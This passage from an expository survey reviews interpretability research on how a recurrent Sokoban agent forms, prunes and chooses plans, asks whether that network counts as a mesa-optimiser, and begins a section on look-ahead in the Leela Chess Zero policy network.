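Bush and colleagues decoded both concepts for every square and drew the results as arrows on the board to show the network's plan. The arrows tend to form paths from boxes to targets, often at the very start of an episode, and following these paths would often solve the level. Some arrows are wrong, even on boards the researchers selected because one layer's plan was complete. The box routes have far fewer mistakes than the agent's routes, which go wrong mostly where the agent walks without pushing a box. The researchers infer that the network works out the box routes first and then fits the agent's walking around them.

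Bush and colleagues also followed the arrows from tick to tick. Some routes grow from a box towards a target, and others grow backwards from a target towards a box. In one level, a route spreads back from the lower-right target over the first five ticks until it reaches the lower-right box. Because the network updates every square at once, several routes can lengthen during the same tick, and a piece that grew from a box can meet a piece that grew from a target. They compare this to bidirectional search, which saves work because each half covers only part of the distance. MCTS searches only forward, one new state at a time.

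Some routes change after they have formed. In one level, the first decoded plan sends the upper-left box down a short corridor to the central target. This cannot work because the box would block the corridor, and the agent could neither get behind it to push it further nor reach another box beyond. Over the following ticks, the arrows in the corridor disappear and a longer route replaces them. In another level, the decoded plan routes two boxes to the leftmost target during the first three ticks. The upper-left box can reach no other target, and during the fourth and fifth ticks the other box's route switches to a target at the top.

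The researchers also altered the levels in ways that never occurred in training. The network still connected boxes to targets when there were five or six of each. It also did this when they removed the agent from the board, although in some of those levels the finished routes later vanished, which nobody has explained. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the network found a way round it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two.

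Those two failures bear on whether the network evaluates its routes. A procedure that compared the available routes should find the shorter one, but one that only repairs broken routes would not. Bush and colleagues similarly conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. If so, it checks whether a route is possible but does not always look for a better one.

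This evidence about growth, rerouting and reassignment comes from five chosen examples of each, in levels that the researchers built by hand to make the plans easy to see. They call the evidence qualitative and do not count how often a decoded route changes from impossible to possible, or from possible to impossible. The examples therefore show that such revisions occur, but not how common they are.

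The researchers measured how the decoded plan changed over time by giving the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and scoring the plan after every tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts and in all three layers. This score, which they describe as the quality of the plan, measures how well the plan matches what the agent went on to do, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad solution. The agent solves more levels when given thinking steps, which suggests that its plans usually get better too.

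Bush and colleagues also measured how many thinking steps the agent needs in the corridor levels described earlier, where a greedy first push seals off the far box and its target. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor without any thinking steps. To solve at least half at the three longer lengths, it needed one, two and three steps, or about one more step for every four squares. A route that grows backwards from the far end would produce this pattern, but so would dead-end marks that spread along the corridor. The decoded plans fit the first explanation better. In five examples with the longest corridor, again chosen by the researchers, the agent's planned path grows back from the far box until it reaches the entrance, and then the first push changes direction.

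### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the decoded plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector to the cell state at chosen squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the score for class *k* at those squares.

The researchers built levels with a short and a long way to do the same thing. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long path. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. The researchers made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected each level to get eight versions, for a total of 200 per type.

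At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five trained probes or five random ones.

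| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained vectors work well, with little variation between probes. Success rates for the random vectors vary widely, averaging 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since a success rate cannot be negative, at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded on more than two thirds of the levels. A meaningless vector can apparently do this because the levels offer only two paths. If the edit disturbs every square of the short path at every step, the agent may avoid that path whatever the vector represents, leaving only the long one.

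The high figures for agent routes are therefore less impressive than they look. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and kept only the direction vectors, success fell for both types of level, but much further for agent routes. Much of the effect on agent routes had come from discouraging the short path. They suggest that the network plans the agent's walking largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes more by extending them. For box routes, success at layer 3 was lower, at 80.6%, but random vectors achieved only 4.1%, so this is the clearest evidence in the table that the content of the vector matters.

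The researchers also varied the strength of the vectors they used for the edits. Weak vectors had little effect, and very strong ones made the interventions fail, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares on the long route helped when the vectors were weak and hurt when they were strong.

DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks gave broadly similar results. A DRC(9,1), with nine layers and a single tick per step, solved 94.2% of unseen levels after 100 million training steps. Probes read both concepts well only in its later layers, and the interventions needed vectors four times as large. Edits to the box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where the network uses the information. Bush and colleagues also report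 preliminary results for a ResNet and for the game Mini PacMan.

### Plans and thinking steps in training

If the agent benefits from thinking steps because it uses them to improve its plan, the benefit should not appear in training before the plan does. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each version because the labels depend on how the agent behaves at that stage. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent failed without thinking steps but solved with five.

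The two measures rose together. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once probes could read both concepts well. Versions that solved more extra levels also showed more improvement in their decoded plans over the 15 extra ticks.

This is expected of a planner, but it is fairly weak evidence, because many of a network's abilities improve during the first fifth of training and would correlate anyway. The link also seems to weaken later. The probes continued to improve somewhat between 50 million steps and the end of training, whereas in the FAR AI replication the gain on medium levels peaked early and then declined, perhaps because the network had learned to finish its plans sooner.

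### Probes on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the FAR AI network and tested them on the hardest set of standard levels, which greedy play cannot solve. Each probe's input is the hidden and cell states of all three layers at one square, 192 numbers in total. The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4%, and the one for agent directions reached 72.3%. These scores pool all the classes, so they are not directly comparable with the macro scores above, but box directions again scored higher than agent directions.

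The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps before they happened. This measure appears to cover only pushes that the agent made, whereas the F1 score also counts predicted pushes that never happened. Even so, 50 steps is a long horizon, since the median solution to a training level takes 30.

Results from the same probes, averaged over many episodes, show how plans change during ordinary play. When the agent was about to start pacing, the F1 score of its decoded plan averaged 51%, compared with 68% at matching moments in other episodes, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. During pacing, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37.

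Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network, and they criticise the earlier interventions for relying on handmade levels and for adding a vector of fixed size whatever the network already represented. Their method makes the smallest change that raises the score of the chosen class to a set value α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the probe's weight vector. If the score already exceeds α, nothing changes. For direction probes, the researchers also set the scores of the other four classes to zero. They made these edits in 24,000 cases from the hard levels and measured how often the agent's next move changed as intended. Edits succeeded in 49.3% of cases with the box probe and 7.1% with the agent probe.

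Bush and colleagues had found the opposite order, with agent routes easier to change than box routes. Differences between the tests may explain the reversal. In an Agent-Shortcut level, both paths lead to the same boxes, so changing the path doesn't interfere with any box route. In a crowded hard level, a different step for the agent usually conflicts with the next planned push. If the network plans box routes first and then fits the agent's route to them, an edit to the agent's direction should work in an Agent-Shortcut level and fail in a crowded one. Taufeeque and colleagues reach much the same view from their own small test levels, where the agent probe could determine which of two equally good paths the agent took but had less influence when the choice affected box routes.

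The researchers also looked for a value attached to each plan, which the earlier study had not tested. A probe that reads the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the network's own estimate of its return, depending on the layer. But the return depends mostly on how many more steps the agent will take, and a probe could compute that by counting the squares on the planned path. Probes that read single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance, and when the researchers inspected these probes, they found no pattern of different values for different routes.

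A revised version of their paper therefore concludes, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. Bush and colleagues describe the same kind of network as carrying out an evaluative search. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because a network could drop a route that a wall blocks without assigning the route a value. That would be a limited form of evaluation, since it predicts a consequence, but not a comparison of values. It would also explain why the network sometimes ignores a shorter route that opens up later.

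### Would any predictable agent have a decodable future?

An agent that follows fixed rules in a game without randomness has only one future from any position. Its activations depend on the same position, so it might seem unsurprising that a probe can predict that future from them. For example, the policy that turns left at the fork whenever there is a wall on the right represents only its next move. A probe that finds its "turn left" signal can still predict that the agent will walk down the whole left corridor.

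This objection is weaker against a probe that reads 32 numbers at a single square than it would be against one that read the whole network at once. To predict that a box will leave a distant square to the left, the probe needs information about that future push at that square, and storing it there is unnecessary if the policy represents only its next action. The earlier failure to decode the agent's action at each of the next ten steps also counts against the objection, because it shows that something can be predictable from the position and still be hard to decode. Those actions are just as predictable from the position as the squares the agent will visit, yet the probes for them did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they read the whole board and had 64 times as many weights.

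*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* also uses the decoded plans to argue that the agent is not relying on a lookup table. The plans become more accurate while the agent stands still, which we would not expect if it were only recalling moves that had worked before.

These replies leave one version of the objection unanswered. The network might compute features that help it choose the next move and happen to correlate with later ones, such as "this square lies on a clear line between a box and a free target". Such features could be represented at individual squares and refined over several ticks. One control would be to probe the same architecture before it has learned to play well. The versions saved early in training come close to this, and probes scored lower on them. But an agent at that stage also behaves more erratically, which makes its future behavior harder to predict from any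 source, so the lower scores could reflect either the lack of a plan or the erratic behavior. Probes alone therefore cannot establish that the network plans, and the case for planning depends on what happens when researchers change the representations.

### Does the added vector change the plan or only the next action?

An intervention could succeed without changing the agent's plan. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the intervention adds the direction vector to the first square of the long path. If that vector only makes the agent step onto that square, and the "never" vectors keep it off the short path, the agent will still arrive by the long path. This would produce the same success rates as changing the plan.

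Bush and colleagues answer by decoding the plan again. After four steps with the intervention, the arrows follow the long route, including through squares that nobody edited. Without it, they follow the short one. This is the right kind of evidence, because an intervention that only steered the agent locally would not change arrows elsewhere. However, they show this in individual examples and do not report how often it happens. The agent may also have moved some way along the long route after four steps. The arrows might then follow that route even if the intervention had only steered the agent onto it, since the network would presumably plan onwards from its new position.

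In some experiments on the FAR AI network, the edits seem to have held the agent to each step without installing a lasting plan. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to dictate the first four pushes. The agent obeyed, but when they stopped on the fifth step, it found a shorter route and switched to it. They report that this happens in most cases when they stop enforcing a poor plan. The result is hard to interpret, because a good planner would also drop a bad plan once it was free to do so. The researchers suggest that the agent may also have switched because they edited only the square where the box stood, so the rest of the board still carried the old plan.

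The researchers also noticed that edits to box directions tended to fail when the forced push would obviously have trapped the box. If the vector drove the action directly, it should work for bad pushes as well as good ones, so these failures would be evidence that the network evaluates the consequences of a push. To allow for such failures, the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box, and the success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%. But the rate would rise with three attempts anyway. If each had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work in about 87% of cases. The higher rate therefore adds no support to the explanation, which depends on what the researchers observed in particular levels.

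A probe's vector is also imprecise, because the direction that best separates the classes may include other features that tend to accompany a planned push. Later work on the network's weights avoids this problem by replacing probes with path channels, which are single channels of the hidden state that mark future moves.

The best answer to the steering objection is an experiment in an appendix by Bush and colleagues. They built 200 more corridor levels, all of which the agent fails without thinking steps because it pushes the near box onto the near target. With thinking steps, it solves the great majority. They then tried to replace the thinking steps with an edit. They added the vector that means the agent will step onto a square on its way into the corridor, and they added it at the target square in the entrance. They added nothing about where the near box should go.

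This edit was highly successful at layer 2, where it led the agent to push the near box aside and solve levels it had always failed. Simple attraction to the edited square would not explain the change, since the fatal push also takes the agent towards that square. Editing the box's direction did no better than random vectors at layer 2 but worked well at layer 3. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned moves at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and changes the box routes afterwards. They judged these runs by whether the agent solved the level and do not report the decoded plans. A simple rule against leaving a box on a square that the agent still has to cross could explain the result. Even that rule would partly meet the second condition for planning, since the network would be rejecting a push because of what it would prevent.

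## How the Sokoban network builds a plan, from its weights

Probes can read a Sokoban agent's planned pushes from its activations, but they don't show how the network arrived at them. That procedure is in the weights, which stay the same on every level after training. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced a large part of the procedure in the FAR AI network, the DRC(3,3) they had also used for the experiments on thinking steps and pacing. They studied the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that carry activation from one channel to another, and then altered weights and activations to test their interpretation. The 2026 conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes much the same mechanisms more cautiously.

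### What the 96 channels hold

The hidden states of the three layers have 96 channels in all. The researchers inspected every one by hand and labelled as many as they could.

| Group | Channels | What high activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in one direction |
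| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move, either at its own square or across the whole board |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The box, agent and combined channels, 59 in all, are called *path channels*. High activation in a box-right channel at a given square means that the agent will push a box right when one is there. The pattern takes some work to see because many channels are offset from the board by a square or two, and some mark a planned move with a strongly negative activation instead of a positive one.

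To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the visible board and the agent's later moves. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66%, compared with 21% using the visible board alone. The result is much less clear for the combined channels, which make up almost half of the path channels. Their correlation averaged 48%, not far above the 40% for unlabeled channels. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds because a simple linear fit misses routes that the network represents and then drops.

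Box and agent channels also differ in how far ahead they reach. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover moves about ten to 50 steps away, the same reach that Taufeeque and colleagues found with probes. Given one square where a push will happen and another where it will not, the activations rank the two correctly more than 95% of the time over most of that range.

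The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will later go down. The short-term right channel is active at that square and suppresses the short-term down channel, while a long-term channel stores the later push. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the stored push moves into the short-term down channel. The two kinds of channel thus give the routes at least a rough order, which the arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded lacked.

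Two experiments tested whether the path channels hold the plan. In the first, the researchers removed what a group of channels had accumulated over earlier steps. They ran the network on the previous observation with an empty memory and copied the resulting activations into the chosen channels, which then held only what a single step of computation puts there. On medium levels, doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers repeated the test on a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

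Most of the memory that matters from one step to the next is therefore in the path channels. The test does not measure a channel's overall importance, because a channel that the network recomputes at every step, such as a next-action channel, could be essential and still show no effect. The 10.5% also allows for some memory outside the labelled plan. The researchers call the unlabelled channels heuristics and report that the network seems to use them more on difficult levels.

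In the second experiment, they edited channels according to their labels at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often they could get the agent to make a different move. An edit counted as a success if any of the alternative moves worked.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, across the whole board | 99.7% (±0.2) |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% (±0.4) |
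| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% (±1.9) |
| Box movement | 86.3% (±2.1) |
| Agent movement | 53.2% (±2.1) |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% (±0.7) |

For the agent's own direction, editing the channels works far better than using the earlier probe. For boxes, the advantage is less than four percentage points and the error ranges overlap, so the channels may be no better than the probe. The channels with near-perfect scores feed almost directly into the choice of action, so their scores are unsurprising.

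The weights also show how a box's route becomes a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, and one kernel copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel one square higher. The agent channels then extend paths to link the agent to the box. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square from the resulting route, and a pooling step spreads that move over the board for the final stage to use. Compared with the decoded plans, the copying kernel is more direct evidence that the network works out box routes before the agent's walking. It also helps explain why edits to the agent's direction work less well, since the agent channels have little influence while the agent is pushing a box.

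### How a path starts, grows and stops

Because the encoder has no nonlinear steps, the researchers could multiply its weights with those of the first gates to get a single nine-by-nine kernel from the pixels to each channel. For a box-right channel, this kernel activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. In the first tick, the network therefore marks short path segments that lead away from boxes and others that lead into targets.

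*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these pieces. Let $R(r,c)$ be the strength of a planned push to the right from the square in row *r* and column *c*, and let $D(r,c)$ be the same for a push down. With only these two directions, and leaving out the gates and the separate layers, the update looks roughly like this:

$$R'(r,c) = a\,R(r,c-1) + b\,R(r,c+1) + t\,[D(r-1,c) + D(r,c+1)] - w\,D(r,c) + E(r,c)$$

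The term with *a* extends a path forwards. A push to the right from the square on the left would bring the box to this square, so the path continues with another push to the right. The term with *b* extends a path backwards from a target. The terms with *t* add turns, such as when a box arrives from above and then goes right. In the trained network, the straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. The term with *w* makes directions compete at the same square. $E$ is the contribution from the image, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

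This simple picture comes mostly from averages over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels that extend box-down paths, many had the expected pattern, but most did not. The average may still describe what the kernels do together, since their effects add up at each square, but someone examining a single kernel would often not recognise its function.

A kernel that always extends a path by one square will also extend it past the end. In one case the researchers show, the box-right kernels spill activation onto the squares of the box and the target. Negative contributions from the image and from the channels that mark targets cancel this activation, and something similar happens at walls. When the agent makes a planned push, the next image shows the box on its new square, and the encoder's kernels erase the completed push from the plan.

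A convolution moves information by only one square, but the network has channels for the same direction in several layers, so a path can grow by several squares within one time step. The LSTM's cell state is designed to serve as memory, but it matters less than the hidden state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The plan therefore persists mainly because the kernels keep rewriting it from one tick to the next.

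### Pruning a route and choosing between rivals

Extension kernels carry negative values as readily as positive ones, so the network uses the same weights to build a route and to abandon it. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path, square by square, and weakens it.

The researchers followed this in a 20-by-20 level. A path growing back from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The straight branch was stronger, as straight extensions are, and it suppressed the other. It then ran up to a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative activation travelled back from the second wall to the junction, and the suppressed branch became active and extended until it met the path from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones, the network kept the blocked branch and drew its route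 through the wall.

The episodes that Bush and colleagues decoded could not show whether the network drops a route because it predicts a bad outcome. The negative value at the wall is close to such a prediction because it marks a push that cannot happen. Reversing that value kept the network from dropping the route.

A result from one level might not hold in others, so the researchers repeated the edit in 512 levels. They looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation of a neighbouring square on the path had turned negative. They then made the neighbour's activation positive. This prevented the drop in 85.1% (±5.0) of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3) in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to competition between directions and to rules against trapping a box, both of which also produce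 negative values in short-term channels.

The edit is somewhat too strong to answer this question, because extension kernels pass positive activation to neighbouring squares. A strongly positive neighbour could keep a planned square active even if that square's activation was falling for some other reason. Setting the neighbour to zero would remove the negative signal without adding support. The 85.1% result therefore shows that neighbouring squares can sustain a route, but it may overstate how often routes disappear because of negative values from obstacles.

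When a box has more than one possible route, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. A small advantage then grows until only one direction remains active, which the researchers call a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. They tested it in a level where a box has two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within a few steps the down-first route had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels do not compete this way, so the network can store a later push at a square without interfering with the present one.

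### A small example by hand

The board below shows how these mechanisms work together. The numbers are invented, and the steps are listed one at a time, although the network runs them all at once. The floor is open to the left of column *a* and above row 1, so the agent can get behind the box wherever it needs to.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **2** | floor | wall | wall | wall |
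| **3** | floor | floor | target | wall |

The box can reach the target by going down twice and then right twice. If it goes right first, it gets stuck at c1.

The encoder creates the plan's starting segments. It gives the box's square a value of 0.5 for "right" and 0.4 for "down", and it gives b3, the square just left of the target, 0.5 for "right".

During extension, each new square gets the value of its neighbour on the path minus 0.1. The right-hand route reaches b1 with 0.4 and c1 with 0.3, and the downward route reaches a2 with 0.3. The piece leading into the target grows backwards to a3 with 0.4. A box pushed down from a2 lands on a3, where the plan already has a push to the right, so the downward route and the piece leading into the target now form a complete route.

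*Pruning.* The wall at d1 has a value of −1.0 in the "right" channel. Each square on the path adds the negative value of the square ahead of it:

- c1: 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7
- b1: 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3
- a1: 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

*Choice.* At the box's square, "right" now has a value of 0.2 and "down" still has 0.4. The network subtracts the opposing direction's value from each, which leaves −0.2 for "right" and 0.2 for "down", so the agent pushes the box down.

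If the directions had competed before the negative value arrived, "right" would have led by 0.5 to 0.4. Changing the wall's −1.0 to +1.0 would have the same effect as the researchers' edit near the second wall. Nothing would weaken the right-hand route, so it would win.

In this example, the network drops the right-hand route because it runs into a wall. No step calculates the return of either route. If the right-hand route had led to a second target, the network would have kept both routes, and the choice would have depended on their strength when they met at the box's square.

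### Repairing a failure on larger boards

The network solved the level with the two walls at 20 by 20 squares but failed on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions, much as it had on the larger zigzag levels. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the failures to the path channels, where activation fades as a path gets longer and dies out after 10 to 15 squares. Training had strengthened the kernels only as much as small boards required.

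They therefore multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining the network. The altered network solved the same level at sizes up to 40 by 40 squares. It also solved the zigzag levels at sizes up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before. At a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The main text of the 2026 version says a factor of 1.4 solved the 40 by 40 level, but 1.2 seems to be correct, because the appendix gives 1.2 for that result and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4.

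A rough calculation shows why a small change could matter so much. If a path keeps 90% of its strength with each new square, it has 35% left after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying by 1.2 turns 0.9 into 1.08, so the path no longer fades, and the network's activation functions keep it from growing without limit. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.26, and a bad route might then grow stronger faster than the negative values from a wall can weaken it, which would fit the failure to backtrack.

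This is a useful test because the researchers found a specific fault and largely repaired it by changing the weights that their account pointed to. But they scaled all the kernels that act on the hidden state, including those that feed channels outside the plan. Scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well, though this more precise change seems to fit their account better. The result is therefore better evidence that long plans fail because they fade than that the researchers have identified all the weights that extend them. Anyone who had seen the activations fade might also have tried stronger weights, without knowing about turns, pruning or competition between routes.

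### One network and what remains unexplained

The 2025 version analyses only one trained network. The researchers argued that separately trained DRCs perform so similarly, including when given thinking steps, that they have probably learned the same algorithm. For the 2026 version they examined four more networks trained from different random seeds and found the winner-takes-all mechanism in most of them. In the rest, either the network chooses between routes in some other way or the analysis missed the mechanism. These results don't show whether a network of another design would learn the same procedure, and the DRC's board-shaped memory and local kernels are unusually well suited to growing paths over a grid.

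Parts of the original network's behaviour also remain unexplained. The agent sometimes moves one box partway, works on a second, and then returns to the first to save steps. The researchers do not know how it determines when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network picks, for no apparent reason.

The researchers reached this account mainly by inspecting channels and kernels by hand. They also tried network pruning, automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, which are popular ways to find structure in a network with less manual work, but none worked well here. They list writing out their account as an explicit causal graph among the unsuccessful methods too. With a working graph, they could have tested the account more strictly by running the described algorithm on new levels and counting how often it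 picks the same route as the network, including when the network fails. Without the graph, the evidence that the separate mechanisms together produce the network's behaviour comes mainly from individual levels and interventions.

### Part of a transition model, and something like a value

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model. In the right channel, for example, the weight that carries activation one square to the right encodes that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. These kernels and the negative values at walls let the network build routes made mostly of legal pushes.

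Unlike MuZero's dynamics function, the kernels do not produce a complete next state. The DRC treats each box separately and never assembles a single representation of where all the boxes and the agent would be after a push. If one box's route blocks another's, the network has to resolve the conflict through interactions between their path channels, because it has no imagined board on which the conflict would appear. The 2025 version also counts the erasure of completed pushes as evidence of an internal transition model. But the network erases a push only after it receives the new board as input, so this step records a change without predicting it.

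The case for a value function is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues call the path activations "analogous to a *value function*" because negative values travel along a route and the strongest route wins. These activations help determine which route the agent follows, but they do not include the penalty for each step, which a true value function would count.

The network favours the route that connects to the target first, whatever its total length. The researchers showed this in a level with a short route of 7 squares and a long one of 13. They set the network's starting activations so that each route was complete except for its last two squares. Both routes then reached the target, but the long one arrived with stronger activation, and the network kept it and pruned the short one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short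 one. In normal play, paths grow from nothing at about one square per convolution, so the shorter route usually connects first.

This also helps explain why the network sometimes kept its old route after Bush and colleagues opened a shorter one. If the old route is already complete and suppresses competing routes, the new one is unlikely to form. The same account fits with why earlier probes didn't find different values for different routes, since those probes targeted the network's estimate of its return. The researchers suggest the network gets that estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels.

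The researchers' claims became more modest between versions. In the June 2025 title, they said they had found "a transition model and value function", and their abstract described mechanisms analogous to parts of classic bidirectional search, with some differences. In the 2026 abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels "part of a learned transition model", the pruning a form of backtracking and the whole procedure "planning-like", and they do not mention a value function. A slide from their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues), uses the phrase "sort of a value function". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The path activations rank routes in a way that affects behaviour, but the ranking depends on obstacles, remaining distance and the strength of straight extension, and it matches expected return only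 when these factors happen to agree with it.

The weights considerably strengthen the case that the network plans, as Bush and colleagues define planning. The network predicts one kind of consequence, that a route will run into an obstacle, and drops routes because of it. This evaluation is narrow, but the definition does not require the network to calculate a return.

### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

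A *mesa-optimiser* is a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Training optimises a network's weights to earn more reward. If the trained network also runs an optimisation process, the two processes may have different goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned goal match the intended one.

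FAR AI studied the Sokoban network because it wanted a real example of a mesa-optimiser. *Pacing Outside the Box* already called the network one before the team had analysed its weights. The 2025 paper claims to settle whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist, citing the network's planning process and its "learned value function" as evidence. The conference talk repeats the claim and defines search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best one by some criterion. The claim is reasonable on that definition, because the network holds alternative routes at the same time, extends them, and keeps the strongest.

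Hubinger and colleagues' definition is harder to meet because it requires an explicitly represented objective. The closest candidates are the entity channels that mark targets, but these show where the targets are without scoring a plan. The path activations give routes different strengths, but the same activations also represent the routes themselves. No one has yet found a separate part of the network that takes a finished plan and returns a score. A sceptic could accept every mechanism described above and still conclude that the network has learned a good procedure for connecting boxes to targets, with the goal built into the procedure.

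Whether a network counts as planning depends heavily on the definition, as an earlier FAR AI experiment shows. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that learned from examples, without reinforcement learning, to mark the path between two points in a maze. It trained on 9 by 9 mazes, and FAR AI ran it on one of 33 by 33. Judging from its output at each step, it marks dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spreads both kinds of mark along the corridors. The marks move past a junction only when one branch is left. The mazes have no loops, so whatever remains at the end is the only path, and the network never has to compare two working routes.

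FAR AI calls the maze network "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too limited for us to learn much from it about more capable systems. The DRC, by contrast, learned from reward, handles several boxes, stores moves for later, and chooses between routes that would both work. But its basic operations are similar, since both networks spread positive values from endpoints and negative values from dead ends. If the maze network counts as an optimiser, the DRC surely does too, but then we can infer little from the label about how flexibly a system pursues its goal.

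A further test would be to edit the entity channels, which mark targets, so that they mark an empty square as a target and hide a real one. If the planned routes then led to the false target, the network would at least have a representation of where boxes should go that can be edited. This alone would not satisfy a sceptic, because the maze network can also connect whatever endpoints it receives. A sceptic would also want evidence that the Sokoban network can rank finished plans by their outcomes, for example by choosing a longer route when it earns more reward.

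The network's goal is hard to infer from its path activations alone. According to the 2025 paper, the learned value function differs from the training reward in harmless ways, because these activations ignore the number of steps. Someone who inspected only the activations might conclude that the agent does not favor shorter solutions. It usually does take the shorter route, but this preference comes from how fast the kernels extend a path, so a search for a stored objective could easily miss it.

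## Look-ahead inside a chess policy network

The policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero has no memory that it can rewrite many times before acting, as the DRC does. It passes a position once through 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that on some hard puzzles this single pass represents a move that the player will make two moves later, and that the network's present choice depends on it. However, the network is not a product of model-free reinforcement learning, because it learned to match the results of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning algorithm, while the DRC learned from reward alone.

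### The network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers generate its training games on their own computers, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) describes. In competition, the program combines its network with MCTS. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without the search. From here on, "Leela" means that network.

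A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs though below the best human players. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later ran a Lichess bot using the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Its ratings were lower, between 2099 and 2306 depending on the speed of the games.

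Leela is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which at first describes the piece on the square and the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The network's 15 layers then update these lists. Jenner and colleagues report that the network has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million.

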